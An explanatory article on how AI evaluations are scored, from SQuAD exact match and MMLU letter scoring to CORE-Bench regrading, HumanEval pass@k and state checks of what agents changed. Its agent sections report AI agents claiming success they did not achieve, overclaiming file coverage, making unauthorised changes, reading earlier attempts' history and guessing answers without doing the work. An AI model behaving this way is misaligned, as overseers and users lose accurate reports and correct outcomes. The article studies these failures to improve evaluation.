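# How AI Evaluations Are Scored: From Exact-Match Answers to Checks of What an Agent Changed

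## What a scorer does and what evidence it can use

An evaluation of an AI system is a test made up of tasks. Each task gives the system an input, such as a question or a request, and has a rule for judging the result. AI companies use evaluations to compare models and to decide whether a new model is ready for release. Government bodies and outside researchers use them to estimate what AI systems can do, including harmful things. All of these uses depend on the judging rule, because an error in it distorts the published percentage.

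*Standard Scorers*, a manual page for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), opens with a simple example. The model is asked "What is the capital of France?", and a program checks whether the reply ends with "Paris". In the field's vocabulary, the question and its judging rule together are the *task*. One try at the task by one model is an *attempt*, and evaluators often run several because a model's output varies between attempts. "Paris" is the *target*, the task's reference answer. For an open-ended question, the target may instead be guidance for whoever grades the answer. The *scorer* is the rule or program that turns an attempt into a score. According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, a scorer in Inspect is a function that receives the state of the task and the target and returns a score, and by default correct, partly correct and incorrect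 answers count as 1, 0.5 and 0.

UK AISI's *Scoring* distinguishes a score, which belongs to a single attempt, from a *metric*, which summarises the scores of a whole evaluation. The usual metric is the average, but others can be calculated from the same scores. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts. Its chance of succeeding three times out of three is about 42%. By the same arithmetic, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is about 98%. A shop that needs reliable service should look at the 42%, while a programmer who can throw away two bad drafts can use the 98%. The *harness* is the software that runs the tasks, records the attempts, applies the scorers and adds up the results.

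An *agent* is a model that can act as well as answer. Software called a scaffold carries out the model's requests to use tools (run a command, query a database, click a button) and returns the results until the model stops. Evaluators let agents do this inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computer or container. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that this is a precaution, because the commands come directly from the agent under test and it is hard to predict what the agent will try. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, Inspect gives every task its own sandbox, so that one attempt cannot disturb another, and a scorer can run commands and read files there just as the agent can. Sharing an environment between attempts can make scores misleading. For example, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier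 attempts.

An agent's attempt leaves two kinds of evidence. The *transcript* is the full record of messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and their results. The *final state* is the state of the files, databases and running programs when the agent stops. The agent's last message is part of the transcript, but it is worth treating separately because it is often the only part a user reads.

### The order-118 example

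An invented task shows how useful each piece of evidence is. A customer asks a shop's agent to cancel order 118, which came to $40, and to refund the money to a gift card that holds $10. The customer has another open order, 119. The correct final state is order 118 cancelled, $50 on the card and nothing else changed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on similar requests. A language model plays the customer, the agent cancels, returns or exchanges orders through tools, and the scorer compares the final database with the single correct outcome.

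Suppose the agent makes three attempts, each on a fresh copy of the shop. In the *correct attempt*, it cancels order 118 and pays $40 to the card. In the *empty attempt*, it changes nothing. In the *excess attempt*, it cancels order 118, pays the $40, and then cancels order 119 too. It ends all three attempts with the word "Done".

| Attempt | Final message | Database at the end | Changes requested in the transcript |
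|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Done" | 118 cancelled, card $50, 119 open | cancel 118, refund $40 |
| Empty | "Done" | 118 open, card $10, 119 open | none |
| Excess | "Done" | 118 cancelled, card $50, 119 cancelled | cancel 118, refund $40, cancel 119 |

A scorer that sees only the final message cannot tell these three attempts apart. A *state check* (a program that inspects the final state) can distinguish them using the database, but only if it looks at order 119. If it reads only the status of order 118 and the balance of the card, it gives the correct attempt and the excess attempt the same score. A scorer that reads the transcript can also distinguish all three, provided it compares the tool calls with the customer's request and the tools' replies were true.

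A scorer gives a *false pass* when it counts an attempt as a success although the agent did not do the task, and a *false fail* when it counts an attempt as a failure although the agent did do it. Here, a scorer that accepts the word "Done" gives false passes to the empty attempt and the excess attempt. The state check that ignores order 119 gives one false pass. A scorer that requires the word "refunded" in the last message gives a false fail to the correct attempt. Adding attempts does not make such errors cancel out, because a model that habitually says "Done" gains from a scorer that accepts messages as evidence, and a model with a terser style loses from one that requires a particular word.

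### Errors from the final message

Anthropic distinguishes what an agent says at the end of an attempt from the *outcome*, which it defines as the final state of the environment. In its example, an agent finishes by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Agents that fail a task often claim to have completed it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 attempts by eight families of models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It counted cases of what it calls false success, in which the agent claims to have completed an action but the environment shows otherwise. False success accounted for 45% of failed attempts in the airline tasks and 48% in the shop tasks. The share was 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state, but a single domain with 15 such cases cannot prove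 that this check made the difference. False success occurred in only about 6% of all attempts, but a scorer that believed the agents would have missed more than a third of the failures.

Agents also sometimes fail to report their successes, so a scorer that relies on their reports can mark successful attempts as failures. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots by writing code, Claude Opus running in Anthropic's Claude Code program succeeded on 34 of 75 attempts. It correctly reported success on 30 of those 34, and on the other four it either reported failure or stopped without giving a verdict. It also claimed success on about 27% of its failed attempts, and OpenAI's Astra did so on 15%.

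*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) sets a strict scoring rule: "The agent's account is never evidence." Its scorer only compares the database before and after the attempt, and the researchers first injected known damage into every type of database in the study to confirm that the comparison would detect it. The rule suits a study of damage, but it would be too strict for a task where the customer also wants to know the new balance on a card, because the agent's reply is then part of the work. For this reason, Yao and colleagues required a passing attempt to produce both the right database and replies containing the figures the customer had asked for.

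### Errors from the final state

A scorer that inspects the final state easily catches the empty attempt. The excess attempt is harder to catch, because the scorer has to confirm both that the requested change happened and that nothing else changed. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) uses terms from the theory of program specification for these two requirements. The *postcondition* is that the requested records exist with the requested values, which here means that order 118 is cancelled and $50 is on the card. The *frame condition* is that everything else, including order 119, stayed as it was.

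Abrich's audit covered two sets of agent tasks: AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena, which runs browser tasks on office software. One AppWorld task asks the agent to send payment requests to the coworkers who still owe their share of a dinner. The benchmark's own solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received the same request twice, and the tests still passed the attempt. The state checks in the audit rejected every attempt that claimed success and wrote nothing. They passed six AppWorld attempts with a duplicate record and all 36 of the WorkArena attempts in which an extra form field was the only fault and the check ran once, after submission. Abrich designed the edits after reading the checks' code, so these counts show that the checks can miss such faults but don't measure how often agents make them.

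*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with an explicit list of the changes the user had authorised. Among the attempts scored as reaching the user's goal, 12.8% also made an unauthorised change. But that figure includes 45 tasks where the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question. The scorer had no goal conditions to test on those tasks, so it counted every attempt as reaching the goal. On the other 156 tasks the share was 4.1%, which is the better estimate of how often an agent does what the user asked but also makes an unauthorised change.

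False fails occur when the scorer accepts only the stored final state but other final states are also correct. A scorer that requires an identical database will reject a correct cancellation if the shop records when it happened, which is why Abrich left timestamps and identification numbers out of the comparison. A vague request can also cause false fails. If the customer had not named the gift card, a refund to the original payment method would be just as defensible, but a check for $50 on the card would fail it. Yao and colleagues put much of their effort into wording each customer's instructions so that only one final database was possible. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and rechecked those the agent rarely or never solved.

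Even a carefully worded task can have solutions its writers did not expect. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of a τ²-bench task and used it to get the customer a result that Anthropic considers better than the one the task's writers had in mind. The scorer marked the attempt as a failure, and an airline might have done the same.

### Errors from the transcript

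A check of the final state can't detect everything that matters. If the shop's rules require the agent to ask for confirmation before it cancels anything, an agent that cancels order 118 without asking still leaves the database correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this limit, and Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure it by having a model read the transcripts of attempts that τ-bench had passed. Depending on the agent and the domain, 27 to 78% of the passes contained at least one violation. The violations range from breaking the shop's policy to leaving a customer's question unanswered, and the verdicts come mainly from a model, so the upper figure should not be read as a rate of serious misconduct. But τ-bench gives its agents a policy they are supposed to follow, so an attempt that passes despite breaking the policy is a false pass.

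Reading a file is another action that changes nothing, so inspecting the files afterwards cannot show whether an agent read them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review every file in a collection and used the transcripts to check which files they had opened. A file counted as opened if the transcript contained a single distinctive line from it. Even so, agents left files unread in 67.9% of 1,140 attempts, and in 80.4% of those incomplete reviews they either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap in their report.

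A transcript records what the agent sent and what the platform replied, which may differ from the final state of the environment. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) notes this limitation in its own audit, which covered every state-changing request in more than 5,800 transcripts. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a case where the two differed. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged reply reporting success, and declared the job finished without checking the order. The transcript would show a request followed by a confirmation. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a milder version as a regular test condition, in which the reply to a real change does not reveal whether the change took effect. An agent that responds by repeating a refund may issue it twice and leave $90 on the gift card.

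A scorer that uses the transcript also has to interpret it. Advani gave τ²-bench transcripts to five model graders and asked whether the agent had completed the task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of false from true successes, none scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. Confident closing language swayed them, so an agent's final message can mislead a grader even when the grader has the whole transcript. The graders, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the models of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

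A program that reads transcripts has the opposite problem. If it requires the agent to look up the order, cancel it and then issue the refund, it will fail an agent that issues the refund first. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls because agents regularly find valid routes that the task's designers did not foresee.

Evaluators adopted these kinds of evidence gradually. Comparing text was already the standard method in 2016, when most tasks were questions. From 2017, researchers began testing generated programs by running them. In 2023, evaluators began using language models to grade open-ended answers, and checks of the final state spread as agents began to act in simulated shops, websites and operating systems. Partial credit for long tasks and the first audits of the checks themselves followed in 2024. Expert judgement of finished work and systematic review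 of transcripts date mostly from 2025 and 2026. The older methods are still in use. For example, Inspect's standard scorers include one that only checks whether the target appears anywhere in the reply.

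## Matching text and multiple-choice letters, from 2016

Comparing two pieces of text takes less work than any other way of scoring an attempt, and a program that does it gives the same result every time. But a right answer can usually be written in many ways, so test designers have mostly restricted what a model may answer.

### Exact match and token F1

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) has 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about passages from Wikipedia articles, and each answer had to be a stretch of text copied from the passage. A model can pick a stretch that is a word too long or too short, so the dataset came with a strict measure and a lenient one. Both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Cleaning up text this way before comparing it is called *normalisation*, and most later text scorers do some version of it.

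*Exact match* is 1 if the normalised answer is identical to a normalised target, and 0 otherwise. *Token F1* gives credit for overlap. It treats the answer and the target as unordered bags of tokens, which here are simply words. *Precision* is the share of the answer's tokens that also occur in the target, *recall* is the share of the target's tokens that also occur in the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

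F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the target is "the red panda" and a model answers "a red panda in Nepal". Normalisation leaves "red panda" and "red panda in Nepal", which differ, so exact match is 0. Two of the answer's four tokens occur in the target, so precision is 2/4. Both of the target's tokens occur in the answer, so recall is 2/2, and F1 is 0.67. If a question has several targets, the scorer keeps the highest F1. The published score is the average over all questions.

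Rajpurkar and colleagues also scored people, by treating one crowdworker's answer as the attempt and the others' answers as the targets. People got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Exact match therefore marked people wrong on nearly a quarter of the questions, mostly because their answers differed from the targets in inessential words. For example, answering "monsoon trough" when the target is "movement of the monsoon trough" again gives an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.67.

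F1 reduces this problem but has a worse one, because it counts shared words and ignores their meaning. If the target is "guilty" and the answer is "not guilty", F1 is also 0.67. The measure is reasonable for SQuAD, where the usual mistake is to start or end a phrase in the wrong place, but much less so for answers that a model writes itself.

According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best F1 on version 1.1 of the dataset rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human score, by then 91.22, in September 2018. But the human score measures how closely one crowdworker's choice of words matches another's. A model that beats it matches the target answers more closely than a person does, but may not be better at reading.

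### Two ways to score multiple choice

Lettered options avoid the problem of correct answers being worded differently, since the target is just a letter. The evaluator still has to work out which option the model chose. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so an evaluator who can see these probabilities can take the most probable option. The evaluator can also let the model write a reply and read the letter from it.

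The two scoring methods can give different results for the same question. Hugging Face, a company that hosts many openly available models, gives an example in its 2023 post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* The model's most probable next word is "Zygote", which is not one of the options. A scorer that compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D still awards the point if the right letter is the most probable of the four, but a scorer that reads the reply does not.

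Hugging Face wrote the post because users had noticed that the LLaMA models scored much lower on its public leaderboard than in the paper that introduced them. The test was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face ran the same models through three programs for scoring it. One was the original code by MMLU's developers, which compares the probabilities of the four letters. HELM, Stanford's evaluation software, reads the letter the model writes. The leaderboard itself used a program from the non-profit EleutherAI, which compared the probabilities of the complete options, meaning the letter followed by the whole text of the answer. These are the results for four of the eight models:

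| Model | Most probable letter (original code) | Written letter (HELM) | Most probable full option (EleutherAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B's score varied by about 15 points depending on the program. The ranking changed too. Falcon 40B trails LLaMA 65B by more than six points in the first two columns but leads it in the third. The two letter-based programs differed by at most 2.4 points on each of the eight models. All three programs put five solved examples before each question. This makes a stray answer such as "Zygote" less likely, which probably explains why the two letter-based programs agree so closely.

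The outlier is the program that scored full options. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long option tends to be less probable than a short one, whether or not it is correct. Dividing the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens reduces this effect, but the result still depends on how probable each option's wording is under the model. The three programs also phrased the prompt slightly differently, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the phrasing from that of the scoring rule. Contributors to EleutherAI's program then changed it to work like the original code, and Hugging Face began recalculating the leaderboard.

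Companies that sell access to closed models do not always reveal token probabilities, so an evaluator who wants to compare all models the same way has to score the letter each one writes. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still found published MMLU scores hard to compare, so it introduced a leaderboard that uses the same simple prompts for every model and publishes all the raw predictions.

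### Correcting for guesses

Blind guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so GPT-NeoX's 26.2% is worth almost nothing. The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a share *s* of the questions and guesses at random among the *k* options on the rest. Its raw score is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*, and solving for *s* gives:

*s* = (raw score − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

With four options, LLaMA 65B's 63.6% becomes 51.5%, and GPT-NeoX's 26.2% becomes 1.6%.

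Comparing a corrected score with a raw one is misleading. Hugging Face rebuilt its leaderboard in 2024 because models had reached the human baseline on MMLU and some other tests, as it explained in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The new version used MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, and reported normalised scores. In the forum thread *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user who had measured 18.61% for the model Llama 2 7B asks why the leaderboard shows 9.57%. The correction accounts for the whole difference, since (18.61 − 10)/90 is 9.57%.

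The formula's weakness is that it assumes guesses are random. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. On held-out questions, it scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. The correction for guessing would lower the MMLU-Pro score only to 34%.

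Some of the clues are easy to spot. One MMLU-Pro question asks for a change in entropy, and nine of its ten options end in the unit J/K, while the correct one is 0, with no unit. In a biology question, the correct option is much longer than the others. MMLU-Pro's developers had used a language model to write the additional wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that this makes the problem worse. Their experiment shows that the clues exist and that adding options does not remove them, but it does not show that ordinary models use the clues when they are also given the question.

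### Finding the answer in a free reply

Dropping the options removes these clues, but then the scorer has to find the answer in a reply that may run to several pages. Scorers commonly use a *pattern*, a formal description of what the answer looks like. A pattern for any run of digits finds 42 in "The answer is 42", but its first match in "After 3 steps the answer is 42" is 3. Evaluators therefore tell the model to end its reply with the answer after a fixed phrase such as "ANSWER:", and extract only what follows that phrase.

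Simpler rules can instead mark wrong answers as correct. If a model is asked for the capital of France and replies "Lyon, not Paris", it passes whether the scorer checks for "Paris" at the end of the reply or anywhere in it.

Comparing strings is not enough to score mathematical answers, because 1/2, 0.5 and 50% can all be the same answer. Inspect's scorer for mathematics extracts the answer, converts it to a standard form and uses SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, to test whether it equals the target. It handles fractions, roots, sets and matrices, among other things. It never runs the answer as code. It also stops after a time limit, because a model could write an expression that takes a very long time to simplify.

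A right answer in the wrong format normally scores 0. If a model solves a problem but omits the "ANSWER:" line, a scorer that looks for this line marks the attempt as incorrect, which is a false fail if the test was meant to measure mathematics. UK AISI has added labels to Inspect that record the reason for the zero as an invalid format when the required pattern is missing, or as no response when the reply is empty. An evaluator can then count how much of a low score comes from formatting. However, a mathematical answer that exceeds the time limit is marked incorrect with no reason recorded, so it looks the same in the results as a wrong answer.

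### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues wanted to keep the stored target without requiring exact wording. In their method, *answer matching*, the model under test receives only the question and responds in its own words. A second language model then receives the question, the response and the target, and judges whether the response and the target mean the same thing. The second model does not have to solve the problem or verify that the target is right.

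To find out whether this works better than multiple choice, they needed trustworthy verdicts on individual answers. For the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, a rule-based program that compares expressions supplied these. They measured agreement with Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This has the same form as the correction for guessing, and for a similar reason. If 70% of the answers are right, a scorer that passes everything agrees with the true verdicts 70% of the time, but its π is slightly below 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. The following figures are for answers by the model Qwen2.5-7B:

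| Scoring method on MATH | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Options hidden, most probable option taken as the choice | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option shown separately, model says true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 judges the answer without the target | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B compares the answer with the target | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 compares the answer with the target | 0.98 |

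About 85% of the errors made by ordinary multiple choice were false passes, where the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer unaided. The true-or-false variant gave a total score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, because its errors cancelled out, but it agreed poorly on which answers were right. The table also shows that a very small model with the target answer does better than a model hundreds of times larger without it.

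MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, have answers in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded the replies by hand. They graded four models' replies to 800 questions from MMLU-Pro and all 198 from GPQA-Diamond. They kept the questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had only one right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. On these, recent models that graded replies by comparing them with the target answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Multiple-choice scores agreed with the human graders much less.

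Accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond questions fell by more than 20% across models when the options were removed, and the best model reached 60%. Some openly available models dropped several places in the rankings, while several of OpenAI's rose. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models given options consider them one by one and so write longer replies.

These results are good evidence that models can now reliably compare an answer with a stored target, but weaker evidence about scoring in general. The human graders made the same comparison, so an error in the target would have misled both them and the models. The selection also removed the questions where matching is hardest, including many in law, history and psychology. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could exploit the comparison, for example by listing several answers so that one might match. They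 suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside as a safeguard.

### Strings that an agent has to earn

Tests of agents still use text matching when the correct answer is a string that is very hard to know without doing the work, such as a password stored on a locked server. Otherwise, an agent's final message is poor evidence of what happened, because the agent can write "Done" without having done the task.

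Security competitions called capture-the-flag work this way. The organisers hide a secret string, the *flag*, behind a weakness in a program, and a team submits the flag to prove that it exploited the weakness. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) turned 40 tasks from four such competitions into a test for agents. In one task, the agent receives the source code of a website with a login page. One file reveals a username and password, and a flaw in another lets the agent get past the one-time code. The agent's copy of the files contains a dummy flag and only the running server has the real one, so an agent that merely searches its own files finds the wrong string.

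The scorer gives 1 if the agent submits the flag or if the flag appears in the output of one of its commands, and 0 otherwise. It can safely search the output because nothing else would print that string. Cybench also has intermediate questions with answers such as "login.php". For those, the scorer checks only what the agent submits, because listing the files would print "login.php" even if the agent had understood nothing.

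A matching flag is only indirect evidence of a successful attack, and it stops being evidence once the flag leaks. Zhang and colleagues chose competitions from 2022 to 2024 to reduce the chance that models had seen the tasks in training, and nearly half the tasks were released after the training cutoff of every tested model but one. That protection weakens with each new generation of models. By April 2026 the test had also become too easy. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in the model's system card, and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about the strongest models.

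Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, applied the same idea to ordinary research. Their 466 questions each have one short answer that takes several steps to find. For example, one question is how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial, and the answer is 90. Mialon and colleagues compare this design to proof of work, a computing technique in which a solution is laborious to find but easy to check. Models are prompted to end with "FINAL ANSWER:" followed by a number, a phrase of as few words as possible, or a list. The scorer normalises the answer according to its type, then compares it with the target. WebArena, a set of browser tasks from the same year, also uses string comparison when the task is to find information.

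GAIA can rely on matching text because none of its tasks requires the agent to change anything. Its designers deliberately left out tasks that involve posting comments, uploading files or booking meetings. Formatting can still cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. One sample question asks for a number of minutes with commas as thousands separators, but the target answer is "White; 5876", without a comma, so a literal comparison would fail a model that followed the instruction.

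Early on, GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%, compared with 92% for people. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best agent scored 64.8% on the 165 public questions. The answers to those questions are also public, so an agent that can browse the web might find them and get the same credit as one that did the research.

### CORE-Bench and the regrading of 2025

CORE-Bench (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) has the same structure as GAIA, but its answers are easier to guess and harder to match. The agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper, has to get the code running, and answers questions about the results, such as a model's accuracy or the label on an axis. It passes a task only if every answer is right. Each task has at least one question that Siegel and colleagues thought nobody could guess, typically one with a numerical answer, so they concluded that no task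 could be passed by guessing.

That conclusion was too optimistic. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used models to search agents' transcripts for flaws in benchmarks, and found tasks with few plausible answers. Some ask only for a colour or a label. When asked for a statistical result, some agents guessed "<0.05", the conventional threshold in scientific papers, without finishing the work. In one task, the agent had to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. It read the labels in the plotting script and ran nothing. The labels were correct, so the agent passed without reproducing the result.

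Mohl and colleagues also found false fails. For one question the target was "blue", and the scorer rejected both "light blue" and the numerical code for a matching colour. Other questions did not specify how many digits to report. A human grader would probably have accepted most of these answers.

Numerical answers caused a subtler problem. Because some programs give slightly different results each time, Siegel and colleagues ran every paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall. With three runs, the standard formula gives a generous range of about five standard deviations either side of the average. But only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary. When all three runs give the same number, the standard deviation is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, so the agent fails if its answer differs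 even in the last decimal place.

These errors came to light in late 2025. The best agent on CORE-Bench's hardest level had scored 21% when the benchmark appeared, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had just scored 42% with the scaffold supplied by the benchmark's developers. The researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code and got 78%. He also reported that some remaining failures looked like scoring mistakes. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) describes how the team then checked the answers by hand over three days. They marked eight tasks as correct where the scoring had been too strict about tiny numerical differences or where the question allowed another reading. They deleted a ninth because its code depended on a dataset that was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

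On the 45 test tasks, this means 35 passes before the review and 42 out of 44 after it. The gain is seven passes rather than eight, so either the deleted task or one of the eight must already have counted as a pass. With nine faulty tasks, even a perfect agent would have scored only about 80% under the automatic rule. Nobody had noticed this limit while agents were scoring 20%, because a false fail is hard to spot among so many real ones. Kapoor adds that strong agents often found correct methods the designers had not expected, and recommends checking the last unsolved tasks of any benchmark by hand.

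The manual review raised the score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 77.8% to 95.5%, but no other entry on the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has a manually validated score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same scaffold has an automatic score of 62.2%, and some of its failures may be due to the same scoring errors. The fair comparison is therefore between the automatic scores, 77.8% and 62.2%, even though the first is known to be too low.

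## Running the code instead of comparing it, from 2017

Programmers can write the same program in many ways, so a scorer that compares code with a stored solution rejects a lot of correct work. Unlike a sentence, code can be run, so a scorer can check what it does instead.

### Database queries

SQL is the standard language for requesting data from a database. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) introduced WikiSQL, a collection of 80,654 questions about Wikipedia tables, each with a reference query that answers it. The paper scored a model's queries by *logical form accuracy*, the share whose text is identical to the reference, and *execution accuracy*, the share that return the same result as the reference when both are run.

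Logical form accuracy fails some correct queries. For the question "which males are older than 18", a query can put the conditions on sex and age in either order and return the same rows. Zhong and colleagues' model scored 48.3% on logical form and 59.4% on execution. Identical queries always return the same result, so the 11-point gap consists entirely of queries that returned the right result but were written differently from the reference. *SQLNet* (2017) added an intermediate measure that converts both queries to a standard form before comparing them. This handles trivial differences such as the order of conditions, but not queries that get the right answer using a different method.

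Some of the queries in the gap may be wrong, because a wrong query can return the right rows by luck. Take an invented question, "Who is 34 or older?", and two small databases. In database 1, Ana is 36, Ben is 51 and Cleo is 29. In database 2, Ana is 34, Ben is 51 and Cleo is 32.

| Condition in the query | Correct? | Rows from database 1 | Rows from database 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| age >= 34 (reference) | yes | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |
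| NOT age < 34 | yes | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |
| age > 34 | no | Ana, Ben | Ben |
| age > 30 | no | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben, Cleo |

Comparing the text wrongly fails the second query. Running the queries on database 1 alone wrongly passes the third and fourth. Running them on both databases scores all four correctly.

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database, and no program can decide this for all pairs of queries. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, approximated this test by choosing databases likely to expose mistakes. They first made an average of 94 slightly altered copies of each reference query, for example by changing 34 to 35, changing ">=" to ">" or dropping a condition. They then generated 1,000 random databases for each database layout. Random numbers would almost never fall near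 34, so they also added the query's own values and close variants of them. They kept a database only if the reference query and an altered copy returned different results on it but the same result on every database already kept. This left about 42 databases per query, and a model's query had to return the right result on all of them.

They applied the method to 21 systems that researchers had submitted to Spider, a harder set of SQL questions. Running each query only on Spider's original database overstated accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average, and by 11 points on the hardest questions. To check their method, they read 100 queries that it had accepted but Spider's official text-based measure had rejected, and found that all 100 were correct.

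Testing on more databases reduces false passes but cannot rule them out. Queries for dogs "younger than average" and "no older than average" return different results only if some dog is exactly the average age, which rarely happens in random data. Random data can also cause false fails. A query that finds the winner of a basketball game by comparing the scores is sensible, but it can fail if the random database records the lower-scoring team as the winner.

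Models can also run queries before they answer. *SeqGenSQL* (2020) describes a system that had reached 92% execution accuracy on WikiSQL, partly by discarding any candidate query that returned nothing. This rule is safe on WikiSQL because the dataset's developers generated only queries with non-empty results, but in a real database it can discard a correct query when no rows match.

### HumanEval and the failure of text similarity

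*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) brought scoring by execution to general programming. Its test, HumanEval, has 164 Python problems. For each one, the model gets the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and writes the rest. The scorer then runs *unit tests*, which call the function with particular inputs and check the outputs. One problem asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, so [1, 2, 3] should give [2, 3, 4]. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and a program has to pass all of them. The model does not see these *hidden tests*, although the description may include a few examples.

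Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because their model, OpenAI's Codex, was trained on code from GitHub, where solutions to many existing programming problems are public. They ran the programs Codex generated in a sandbox with restricted network access.

Researchers had mostly scored generated code by its similarity to a reference solution, often with *BLEU*, a measure from machine translation that counts how many short sequences of words two texts share. For the list problem, the reference solution is a single line that returns "i + 1" for each number i. Changing the plus to a minus makes every answer wrong but leaves the text almost identical, while a correct solution that builds the list in a loop looks quite different from the reference.

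Chen and colleagues compared the BLEU scores of Codex's working and broken programs. The two ranges overlapped heavily, and broken programs often scored higher than working ones. *VerilogEval* (2023) shows the same overlap for two problems in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. A higher BLEU score is therefore poor evidence that a program works. Similarity measures are still used in training, where a pass-or-fail score gives little information about a model that nearly always fails. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) uses a measure related to BLEU to monitor the stability of training, but never to choose between models.

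### pass@k

The measure *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes all the tests. An evaluator could make exactly *k* attempts per problem and see whether any of them passes, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem and calculated pass@k from those:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of attempts, *c* is the number that passed, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The denominator counts every selection of *k* attempts, and the numerator counts the selections that contain only failures. Their ratio is the chance that *k* attempts chosen at random all failed. The published score is the average over all problems.

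Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass. Then:

- pass@1 = 1 − C(7, 1)/C(10, 1) = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30
- pass@5 = 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 = 0.92

pass@8 is exactly 1, because only 7 attempts failed and any selection of 8 must include a success.

Chen and colleagues warn that calculating pass@5 as 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, which gives 0.83, produces a biased estimate. The formula allows the same failed attempt to be picked more than once, so its results are too low on average.

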